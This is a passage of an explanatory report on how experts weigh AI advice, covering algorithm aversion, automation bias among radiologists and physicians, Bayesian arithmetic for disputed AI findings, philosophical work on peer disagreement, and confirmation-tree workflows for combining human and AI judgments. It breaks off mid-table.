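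In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph of a man and advised them that he weighed 163 pounds, one pound less than his true weight. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true because the number was an average of earlier participants' guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their own first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people (weights of advice of 0.45 and 0.30). The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and when they guessed whether two strangers would find each other attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, and on average they predicted that people would prefer human advice.

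This is more compatible with the admissions experiments than it seems, because nobody in Logg's experiments had seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants were also fairly willing to use the model before they saw it perform. People are also less willing to defer to an algorithm when the alternative is their own opinion. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

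People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues told one group that an algorithm had drawn on the guesses of 314 people. The best response was to give the algorithm's advice a weight near 1, abandoning one's own guess almost entirely, but participants gave it a weight of 0.34.

Attempts to reproduce algorithm aversion have had mixed results. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues planned to test a way of reducing the aversion but did not find it in two preregistered studies. Their participants discounted advice less when they believed it came from an algorithm. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to mark answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect, telling them the answers came from either human economists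 or AI chatbots. The participants did not systematically favor the economists. A general dislike of machines therefore looks doubtful. Dietvorst's narrower claim, that people forgive a machine's visible errors less readily than a person's, has held up better, though Antoniou's experiment did not test it.

### Following wrong advice

Doctors in several trials have made the opposite error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

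| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Real software would also have to be very poor to be wrong in 12 out of 40 cases. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong.

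Training doctors to use AI does not reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six fictional cases. About 70% did. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the six cases. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that this group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for physicians who got error-free suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was about 23 points.

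Both groups in Pakistan had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that comparison. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time with the AI. When the software withheld its doubtful predictions, their accuracy recovered to 62%, but withholding them also led clinicians to miss more real conditions.

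Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the AI label. A hospital might therefore see much the same deference if its staff took advice from an equally fallible colleague instead of software.

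In a 2026 lung pathology trial, the software's wrong predictions did little harm, mainly because there were few of them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that a wrong prediction turned a pathologist's correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the pathologists were not especially good at resisting the software when it was wrong, which happened in only 120 observations. In 93 of those, the pathologist ended up with the software's wrong answer, and in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without its help. The pathologist had therefore been right alone in at most 39 of the 120, and switched to the wrong answer in 12 of them, which is at least 3 in 10.

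Doctors can also fail to use good advice from the same kind of AI that misleads them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Outside the laboratory, the AI's influence can be hard to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot, but the similarity could also mean that they ignored it when it was right.

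### What pushes people toward each error

People reject a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes, and they stop checking it after a long run of correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human checking as the safeguard, because the checking gets worse as the software improves. The total number of errors that get through matters most, and it can still fall if the software improves faster than people's attention declines.

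*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify, which fits Bogert's finding about crowd photographs. Explanations often don't help. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. An explanation helps only if the expert uses it to look for mistakes, and a busy expert may instead trust the advice because it comes with an explanation.

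The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although the study may have had too few cases to detect a change. It did seem to make the bias more severe, pulling the pathologists' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. People under stress can also reject a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew was under extreme stress and rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

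Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful about training than the Pakistani trial suggests. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at the U.S. military academy at West Point to identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets used the advice more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches its students about AI, but it also selects them, so the experiment can't show that teaching made the difference. It was also a survey exercise with only a little course credit at stake.

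### Seniority and experience

Greater experience at least partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch's study from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI more often. But experience can also make people reject good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

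Logg and colleagues found something similar among professionals. They compared 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph. They also forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by mid-2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, whatever its label, and forecast less accurately than the public when given algorithmic advice.

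The experts in this experiment distrusted human advisers as well as algorithms, so it doesn't prove that experts distrust algorithms in particular, as people sometimes claim. The loss of accuracy is also based on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It put the chance of the cyber sanctions at 12%, and they came two days before the deadline. The result on weight of advice is more informative. Special knowledge is unlikely to explain why the experts discounted advice across the whole set, since knowing about geopolitics doesn't help anyone guess a stranger's weight or Tesla's sales.

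People with moderate experience may gain the most from a machine's advice if experience improves judgment but also reduces willingness to listen. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found this pattern among corporate IT support workers who solved problems both by hand and with an algorithmic tool. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The most experienced were best able to recognize its mistakes, but they also rejected its good advice. Interviews suggested that they felt more accountable for what might go wrong if they followed the tool's advice. An organization can address this concern by making clear who is accountable for the result when an expert follows the agreed procedure.

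Experts also need some way to engage with a result they disagree with. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed how radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. In all three, the tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the radiologists in one department consistently used the results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning each result and relating it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments had not, and left the results out of their decisions.

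A radiologist who gets an unexplained number from a tool cannot find out whether the tool detected something she missed or made a mistake, and she still has to sign the report. If she rejects the number, it would be unfair to call that simple aversion. Questioning each result takes time, which a hospital has to provide if it wants its radiologists to do more than glance at the tool's output.

### How experts look when they use a machine

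A senior expert may also worry that consulting a machine will make them look weak. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found no such penalty in medicine. They showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one version, the technician checked doubtful points in a reference book. In another, he asked an AI system to check them, and in a third, the AI monitored the whole scan without being asked. The technician's average rating for expertise was 4.6 with the book and 5.0 when he asked the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. With automatic monitoring, it was 5.7. In data from an earlier experiment on academic advisers, none of these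 arrangements detectably changed perceived expertise.

In some versions, the technician made two mistakes in view of the patient and then corrected them. The scan always succeeded in the end, but viewers thought less of the technician when he had made mistakes, while their trust in the AI hardly changed. So an expert has some reason to dislike a reviewer that exposes mistakes in front of clients, even if its corrections are good. Delivering findings to the expert privately first would reduce the harm to the expert's reputation, provided the expert cannot suppress them.

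The viewers in Kim's experiment played patients, but an expert may care more about what colleagues think. The AI was also always right, and the technician always followed its advice, so the experiment does not show how people regard an expert who overrides a machine. The jury experiments come closer to testing this, and their participants harshly judged radiologists who had rejected a correct finding.

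### Telling bias from better information

In Dietvorst's experiments, the person and the model had the same data, so the person had no good reason to expect to beat a more accurate model. A working expert may have information that the machine lacks, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, and is then right to discount its advice. A low weight of advice therefore doesn't prove bias. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) add in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that preferring a human is not a mistake where humans generally outperform the algorithm.

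An expert's feeling of knowing more than the machine is weak evidence that they do, though. Dietvorst's participants rated themselves better than the model at finding underappreciated applicants, although they had no information that the model lacked. The evidence is stronger when the expert can name the missing fact and somebody can confirm that the machine didn't have it. If such facts explain the overrides, overrides that cite one should prove right more often than those that don't, and the expert should mostly stop disagreeing once the software receives the same facts. Researchers can also repeat Logg's comparison by giving experts identical advice, labeled as coming from either a human or a machine. If the label alone changes how much weight experts give the advice, private information can't explain the difference.

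Counting how often an expert's overrides are right is a limited test of her judgment, because when most findings are false, most overrides will be right by chance. Of the 135 findings in the earlier table, 40 were correct and 95 were false. If an expert dismissed 80% of them at random, she would throw out 76 false findings and 32 correct ones, so about 70% of her overrides would be right. Of the 27 findings she accepted, 8 would be correct, the same 30% as in the full set. An expert with useful knowledge might dismiss the same 76 false findings but only 10 correct ones, and 61% of the findings she accepted would then be correct.

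The better measure is therefore how much more often an expert rejects wrong advice than right advice. By a rough calculation from Dratsch's figures, the very experienced radiologists rejected about 18% of the right suggestions and at least 46% of the wrong ones, so they could distinguish the two, though imperfectly. The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and at least 20% of the wrong ones, which is little evidence that they could. The measure also detects automation bias, because an expert who accepts nearly everything will reject right and wrong advice at almost the same rate.

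Outside an experiment, this requires knowing whether the findings the expert dismissed were correct, and organizations seldom collect that information. Studies of hiring and bail decisions have found ways to estimate it. A hospital or software company could instead follow up a random sample of dismissed findings. It would also need to record the expert's judgment before showing the machine's result, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the expert agreed with the machine or gave in to it.

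## Weighing one disputed finding

Following up a sample of dismissed findings shows how reliable an expert's overrides are in general, but the results come too late for someone who must settle one case today. That person should restate the finding as a claim somebody can check, look for evidence that neither side has used, and ask what each side knew. If doubt remains, simple arithmetic shows how much weight the expert's dismissal deserves and whether to act on the finding anyway.

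### Stating the claim and checking it

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, and benchmarks contain mistakes too. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models look for such mistakes. Their instructions would suit most automated reviewers. Each finding must describe a single problem, so the model has to report two problems separately if one could be fixed without the other. The model must quote the lines it objects to and recommend a repair. It may report a bug only when it can point to a concrete error, such as code that contradicts the written task, and must label everything else a warning.

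The reviewing model found that one task required the AI being tested to analyze a file called "ecg_1000hz.csv", while the official solution loaded a different file. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the task instructions with the solution, even if they don't trust the reviewing model. If the model had said only that the task was badly specified, the benchmark's authors could have argued about it indefinitely.

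Restating a finding also separates facts from standards. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge criticisms of research papers one at a time. One criticism, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who assessed it agreed that the details were missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to publish it. The model was right about what the paper lacked, but whether physicists should publish more is a separate question that an editor can't settle by rereading the paper.

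Sometimes one side has looked at evidence that the other has not. GPT-5.2 found that a paper's main equation did not clearly match its algorithm, and opened the submitted code to compare them. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist assessing the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes so much time. When other reviewers haven't checked for a problem, their silence is little evidence either way about whether it is real.

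Checking the paper can also quickly show that a finding is wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-quality paper for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper corrected for it, with an equation and several lines of text. A reader who knew only that the model was usually right, or that the bias was well known, might have sided with the model.

### What each side knew

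In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines trusting a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain, while secretly having seeded the clouds. It would be foolish to adopt the 5%, but also foolish to ignore the forecaster. The sensible estimate is the one she would give if she knew about the seeding. If *H* is the claim, *P′* the adviser's probabilities and *X* the extra information, the rule is:

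*P*(*H*, given that the adviser has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*, given *X*)

This rule generalizes Meehl's broken-leg case. An expert who has a fact the software lacked should ask what the software would have reported with that fact, and can sometimes find out by adding it and running the software again. The rule assumes complete trust in the adviser's judgment, which Elga thinks is rarely justified, but the question is useful even when trust is partial.

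*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that is harder because each side has information the other lacks. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, based on how similar patients fared. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who seems stable and is worried about bleeding after a bad experience with these drugs. The software's recommendation might lead the doctor to reconsider and prescribe a short course. This compromise is possible because treatment can vary by degree. A dispute over whether a tumor is present usually needs a different kind of answer, because the tumor is either there or not.

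### How much an expert's dismissal should count

Suppose that the checks are inconclusive and the expert still thinks the finding is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the software produced 40 correct findings and 95 false alarms, so the odds that a given finding was correct were 40 to 95. Suppose the expert dismisses 30% of the real problems and 90% of the false alarms, and that her mistakes are independent of the software's. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new odds:

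odds after dismissal = odds before × (share of real problems dismissed / share of false alarms dismissed)

= 40/95 × 0.30/0.90 = 12/85.5

| | Real problems | False alarms | Chance that a finding is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Expert accepts the finding | 28 | 9.5 | 75% |
| Expert dismisses the finding | 12 | 85.5 | 12% |

Her dismissal is good but not conclusive evidence against the finding. It lowers the chance that the finding is correct from about 30% to about 12%.

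The starting odds should come from the software's record on similar items, not from the confidence it reports. Tu and colleagues had their models attach a probability to each finding, but they warn that these probabilities are not calibrated, so findings marked 80% may not be right 80% of the time.

### Acting on a finding that is probably wrong

As before, *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *M* the harm from a miss and *C* the harm from acting on a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, the break-even point, *C*/(*C* + *M*), is about 5%.

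The dismissed finding has a 12% chance of being correct, so the expert is probably right. The organization should still investigate, because ignoring all 97.5 dismissed findings would do 240 units of harm (12 misses at 20 units each), while acting on them all would do 85.5. For an expert who dismisses 90% of false alarms, her dismissal alone would justify dropping a finding only if she dismissed fewer than about 11% of real problems.

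Most organizations can also investigate before deciding. If an investigation costs *K* and reliably shows whether the finding is correct, it beats ignoring the finding when *K* is less than *p* × *M*, and beats acting immediately when *K* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If an investigation costs a tenth as much as a needless action, it is the best choice for any probability between 0.5% and 90%. Within that range, disputes over whether a finding has a 10% or a 40% chance of being correct are often pointless, because the decision would be the same.

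The calculation assumes that somebody has time to investigate. If a reviewer produces more findings than the staff can check, *K* must include the other work they put off, and they should start with the findings that have the largest *p* × *M* per hour of checking.

### When mistakes are related

People and software tend to find the same cases hard, which lowers the 12% chance that a dismissed finding is correct. In the example, the software missed 10 of the 50 real problems, and an expert with a 30% miss rate would miss 15. If her 15 include 9 of the software's 10, she dismisses only 6 of the 40 real problems that the software caught. Her dismissals then contain 6 real problems and 85.5 false alarms, so a dismissed finding has about a 7% chance of being correct. This makes her dismissal more convincing, because she usually catches the problems that the software catches.

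Related mistakes about sound items have the opposite effect. If harmless shadows that fool the software often fool her too, she might dismiss only 60% of the false alarms, or 57 of the 95. With 12 real problems among her dismissals, the chance that a dismissed finding is real rises to 17%. If both kinds of mistake are related, the chance is 6 out of 63, or about 10%. All these figures exceed the 5% break-even point, but if the problem were less serious, they could lead to different decisions. An organization should therefore measure how well the expert judges the software's findings, because her accuracy on ordinary work may be a poor guide.

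A manager can also easily count one opinion twice. Suppose an expert approves a piece of work, the software flags it, and she dismisses the flag. A manager who treats these as two independent judgments would multiply the odds by one-third twice, get a probability of about 4.5%, and drop the finding. If she dismissed the flag for the same reason she approved the work, she has made only one judgment, and the probability is still 12%.

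### Can software be an expert's peer?

Philosophers have a related dispute about how far people should change their minds when an equally good judge disagrees. Elga defends the *equal-weight view*, under which a person who learns that a peer disagrees should think the peer is at least as likely to be right. He counts someone as a person's peer on a question if that person thinks the two would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed.

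Elga's main argument concerns two friends who watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won, but are never told the results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right in each disagreement. After many races, she could conclude that she is a much better judge than her friend, just by comparing their answers and assuming that her friend made most of the mistakes. That is absurd, since she has learned nothing about who was right. Elga calls this bootstrapping, and concludes that she was never entitled to the 70% confidence.

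The view allows a person to favor their own answer when something about the disagreement supports it. If one diner calculates a share of a modest bill as $28 and the other says $280, the first can be confident, because people who find an answer absurd are usually right. The first diner has less reason to be confident if the other finds $28 equally absurd and past disputes of this kind have gone both ways.

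Opponents of the equal-weight view think it gives too much weight to opinions and too little to evidence. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that, on this view, two people with badly supported beliefs could make them reasonable just by splitting the difference. He thinks the right response depends on all the evidence, including how strongly the original facts support each side. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that because many philosophers reject the equal-weight view, anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that views of this kind have had a largely negative reception.

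Kelly's point is a good reason to check a disputed finding before counting opinions. Elga's argument applies best to disputes that remain after the check, when neither side can show the other's mistake. It is also a reason to avoid a common habit, in which an expert assumes that she was right in each dispute, counts the software's findings as errors on that basis, and concludes that the software is unreliable without having tested it.

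The philosophers Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens ask what a dermatologist should do when an algorithm contradicts her and both are about equally confident. Pozzi and colleagues report that Grote and Berens think deferring can be reasonable, because developers probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several expert clinicians, so disagreeing with it would be a little like disagreeing with a panel. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of high accuracy are often inflated, and that good performance doesn't make software an authority whose verdict replaces the other evidence. An algorithm trained on experts' opinions can also learn the mistakes they share, which limits the comparison to a panel.

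A machine can be a peer under Elga's definition, which concerns only how often each side is wrong when they disagree. But which side is wrong more often can depend on which one reports the problem. In the 1,000-item example, the expert is right in 88% of the cases where the software flags an item and she dismisses the finding. If she judges the remaining items equally well, she will flag 92.5 that the software cleared. Only 7 of those will have a real problem, so the software is right in 92% of these disputes. In both kinds of dispute, the side that says nothing is wrong is usually right because problems are rare. The expert's record in the first kind therefore doesn't show that she is better in general.

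### Who has to justify the decision

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that diagnostic software cannot be a peer, because being a peer takes more than a good record. In their view, a doctor must justify rejecting a colleague's diagnosis, but not agreeing with it. Two doctors can settle a disagreement by giving each other reasons, but software can't do this because it finds statistical patterns and does not respond to arguments. They conclude that when the software disagrees with the doctor in charge, she has a result she can neither confirm nor refute, and must justify whatever she decides.

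They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor must give an opinion if the software contradicts the first. If the software agrees with the first doctor, nothing more is needed. To explain why a good record is not enough, they imagine a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, however accurate the colleague used to be, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

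Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, dispute the first premise. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so agreement needs justification too. If nobody can see how the software reached the same diagnosis, the doctor can't be sure that the agreement confirms anything. Consistency would then require consulting another doctor in every case, and the software would take more time than it saved. They regard this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

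Agreement between the expert and the software can mislead, but if another doctor's time is limited, it should go to the disagreements. In the example, the expert and the software would both clear 772.5 items, of which 3, or about 0.4%, have a real problem. That is far below the 5% break-even point and about a thirtieth of the chance that a finding the expert has dismissed is real. Even if the expert overlooks 9 of the 10 problems that the software missed, the figure is only about 1.2%.

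This defense fails if the doctor saw the software's answer first and adjusted her own to fit. To prevent this, Kempt and Nagel suggest in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that the software respond only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

The rule also takes time, and Pozzi and colleagues point out that a patient with a clot needs prompt treatment. They add that a second doctor might recommend a third treatment, leaving the first doctor with more disagreement than before.

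The claim that software can't exchange reasons has held up less well than the rest. Kim, Yoon and colleagues released a reviewing tool that lets an author challenge a criticism, which the AI then defends or concedes. The AI might concede only because the author persisted, and the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced its finding. Still, a second person can check a written reason without knowing where it came from. But an AI model that gives reasons still can't be held responsible to a patient for the outcome.

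### What happens when people check each criticism

The arithmetic depends on how often findings are correct, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues estimated for written criticisms. The 45 scientists in their study spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest came from three leading AI models of late 2025, which could read the papers' code and search the literature. A scientist in the field judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether it had sufficient evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

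| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers told them to report at most five major issues, while human reviewers also listed small ones. More than half of the scientists' comments on the models' weaknesses concerned ignorance of a field's customs, excessive demands, or claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. An expert who rejects an AI criticism should easily be able to say which of these problems it has.

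About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. Suppose an expert again dismisses 30% of correct criticisms and 90% of incorrect ones. An unmatched criticism that she dismisses still has a 60% chance of being correct. The chance that it is also significant and well supported starts at 48%, and falls to about 24% after a dismissal if she dismisses 30% of the criticisms that meet this higher standard and 90% of the rest. Flags on mammograms are much less likely to be correct to begin with, so an expert who is used to dismissing those should not dismiss a strong model's written criticisms as readily.

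Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than it seems, so the same complaint from three models should not count as three independent confirmations. When the researchers paired criticisms of the same paper by two different models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The five-issue limit probably explains part of this overlap, since models that report only the main problems will tend to choose the same ones.

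An audit by Tu and colleagues found serious mistakes in work that experts had already checked. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had been through several rounds of review involving nine subject experts. The audit still found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed, some of which made tasks unsolvable. On 50 bioinformatics tasks from a second benchmark, independent experts had corrected 24 issues. The audit's five models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. Auditing these 50 tasks cost less than $15.

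The models also produced 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections, and the researchers sorted through them all:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no harm shown | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information already supplied | 44 |
| Valid but unimportant clarification | 44 |
| Strong sign of a contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

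The last 24 findings described five separate problems, because several models had reported the same ones. Sorting all the findings took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, because every finding cited its evidence and most were easy to dismiss at a glance. Five possible defects in a published benchmark seem well worth an hour, even with so many unhelpful findings. The researchers did the sorting themselves, though, and they call the five problems possible, not confirmed.

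### When expert opinion is the ground truth

One of the five shows why an automated reviewer's accuracy is hard to measure. An official solution silently dropped two samples that the task never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the expert corrections omitted it. Anyone scoring the models against those corrections would count a probably correct finding as a failure. Tu and colleagues therefore call their figure a rate of agreement with humans, not the share of findings that are correct.

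The distortion can be severe. Suppose the expert in the example labels all 1,000 items, catching 70% of the 50 real problems and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound items. She labels 130 items as flawed, 35 of them correctly. Scored against her labels, a perfect reviewer that flagged exactly the 50 real problems would seem to have a positive predictive value of 70% and to catch only 27% of flaws. Software that reproduced her labels, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score. This is Elga's bootstrapping again, because the test treats the expert's opinion as the correct answer.

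A second expert helps less than one might hope. In the study of scientific papers, two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct in 86% of cases. But both called most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers prefer another measure, which gives 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is so common. The low kappa is still informative for disputed findings, because when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time, by a rough calculation from these figures. The scientists also rated how significant each criticism was, and they chose the same one of three levels in 60% of cases.

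Experts can also disagree because they have different priorities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use shared instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their ratings scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Their differences were systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural background.

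Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but the interviews suggest that averaging more ratings would not solve the problem, because the average might match nobody's idea of good care. If software flags a response as unsafe and a psychiatrist dismisses the finding, another competent psychiatrist might well accept it.

If a biopsy, a source file or a test run can settle the question, an organization should use that as ground truth, even if it is slower than asking an expert. Otherwise, the organization can have two experts judge the same items separately, without seeing the software's answer, and publish how often they agree. If they disagree as much as these psychiatrists did, the organization has to choose a standard before anyone can say whether the software or the expert was wrong.

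## Keeping judgments independent and breaking ties

Several of the calculations so far assume that the expert and the software judged a case separately. In practice, one often sees the other's answer first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. An organization controls this by deciding who sees what, and in which order.

### Two workflows

In the usual workflow, the software examines the case, and the expert reviews its result and decides. Sometimes the expert writes down an answer before seeing the software's and then reconsiders it, but the same expert still makes the final decision.

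Alternatively, an expert and the software judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second expert judges the case, and that expert's answer is final. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "hybrid confirmation tree". At least one human has approved every final answer, and nobody has to decide whether to give up their own answer.

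Let *h* be the first expert's accuracy, *a* the AI's and *t* the tie-breaker's. If their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the whole procedure is:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*t* + (1 − *h*)*at*

Suppose the first expert is right in 80% of cases, the AI in 85% and the tie-breaker in 80%.

| First expert | AI | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.68 | The right answer stands |
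| Right | Wrong | 0.12 | The second expert decides |
| Wrong | Right | 0.17 | The second expert decides |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.03 | The wrong answer stands |

The second expert sees 29% of the cases and gets 80% of those right, so the tree's accuracy is 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 0.912. That is higher than the accuracy of the AI alone (0.85), either expert alone, or a majority vote of three such experts (0.896). The tree takes an average of 1.29 expert judgments per case, while the vote would take 2.32 even if the third expert voted only when the first two disagreed.

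The advice workflow gets the same 0.68 from cases where the expert and the AI agree, but the first expert settles her own disagreements with the AI. To reach 0.912, she would have to settle them as accurately as a colleague who had not yet taken a position.

### Shared mistakes

Experts with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose the tie-breaker is right 95% of the time when the first expert was right, but only 50% of the time when the AI was right. Accuracy then falls to 0.68 + 0.12 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.50 = 0.879. The tree is still more accurate than the AI alone, but by three percentage points instead of six.

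When the first expert makes the same mistake as the AI, it is harder to notice because nobody reviews the case again. In the table this happens in 3% of cases. If it happened in 10%, with the expert and the AI each as accurate as before, the tree's accuracy would be 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.87. Even a perfect tie-breaker could raise it only to 0.90. An organization can estimate how common these shared mistakes are by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second expert.

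### Testing the tree on existing data

Berger and colleagues compared the two workflows using ten datasets from earlier experiments. In four of them, doctors had judged skin lesions or growths seen during a colonoscopy. In the others, people had judged online reviews, news headlines, possible deepfake videos and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. The data covered 3,220 cases and 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had answered without seeing the AI's advice and worked out what the tree would have decided for each pair. They compared these decisions with the answers people gave after seeing the advice.

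The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

The advantage came from how each workflow settled disagreements. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Workflow | AI right, person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, person right (13% of cases) |
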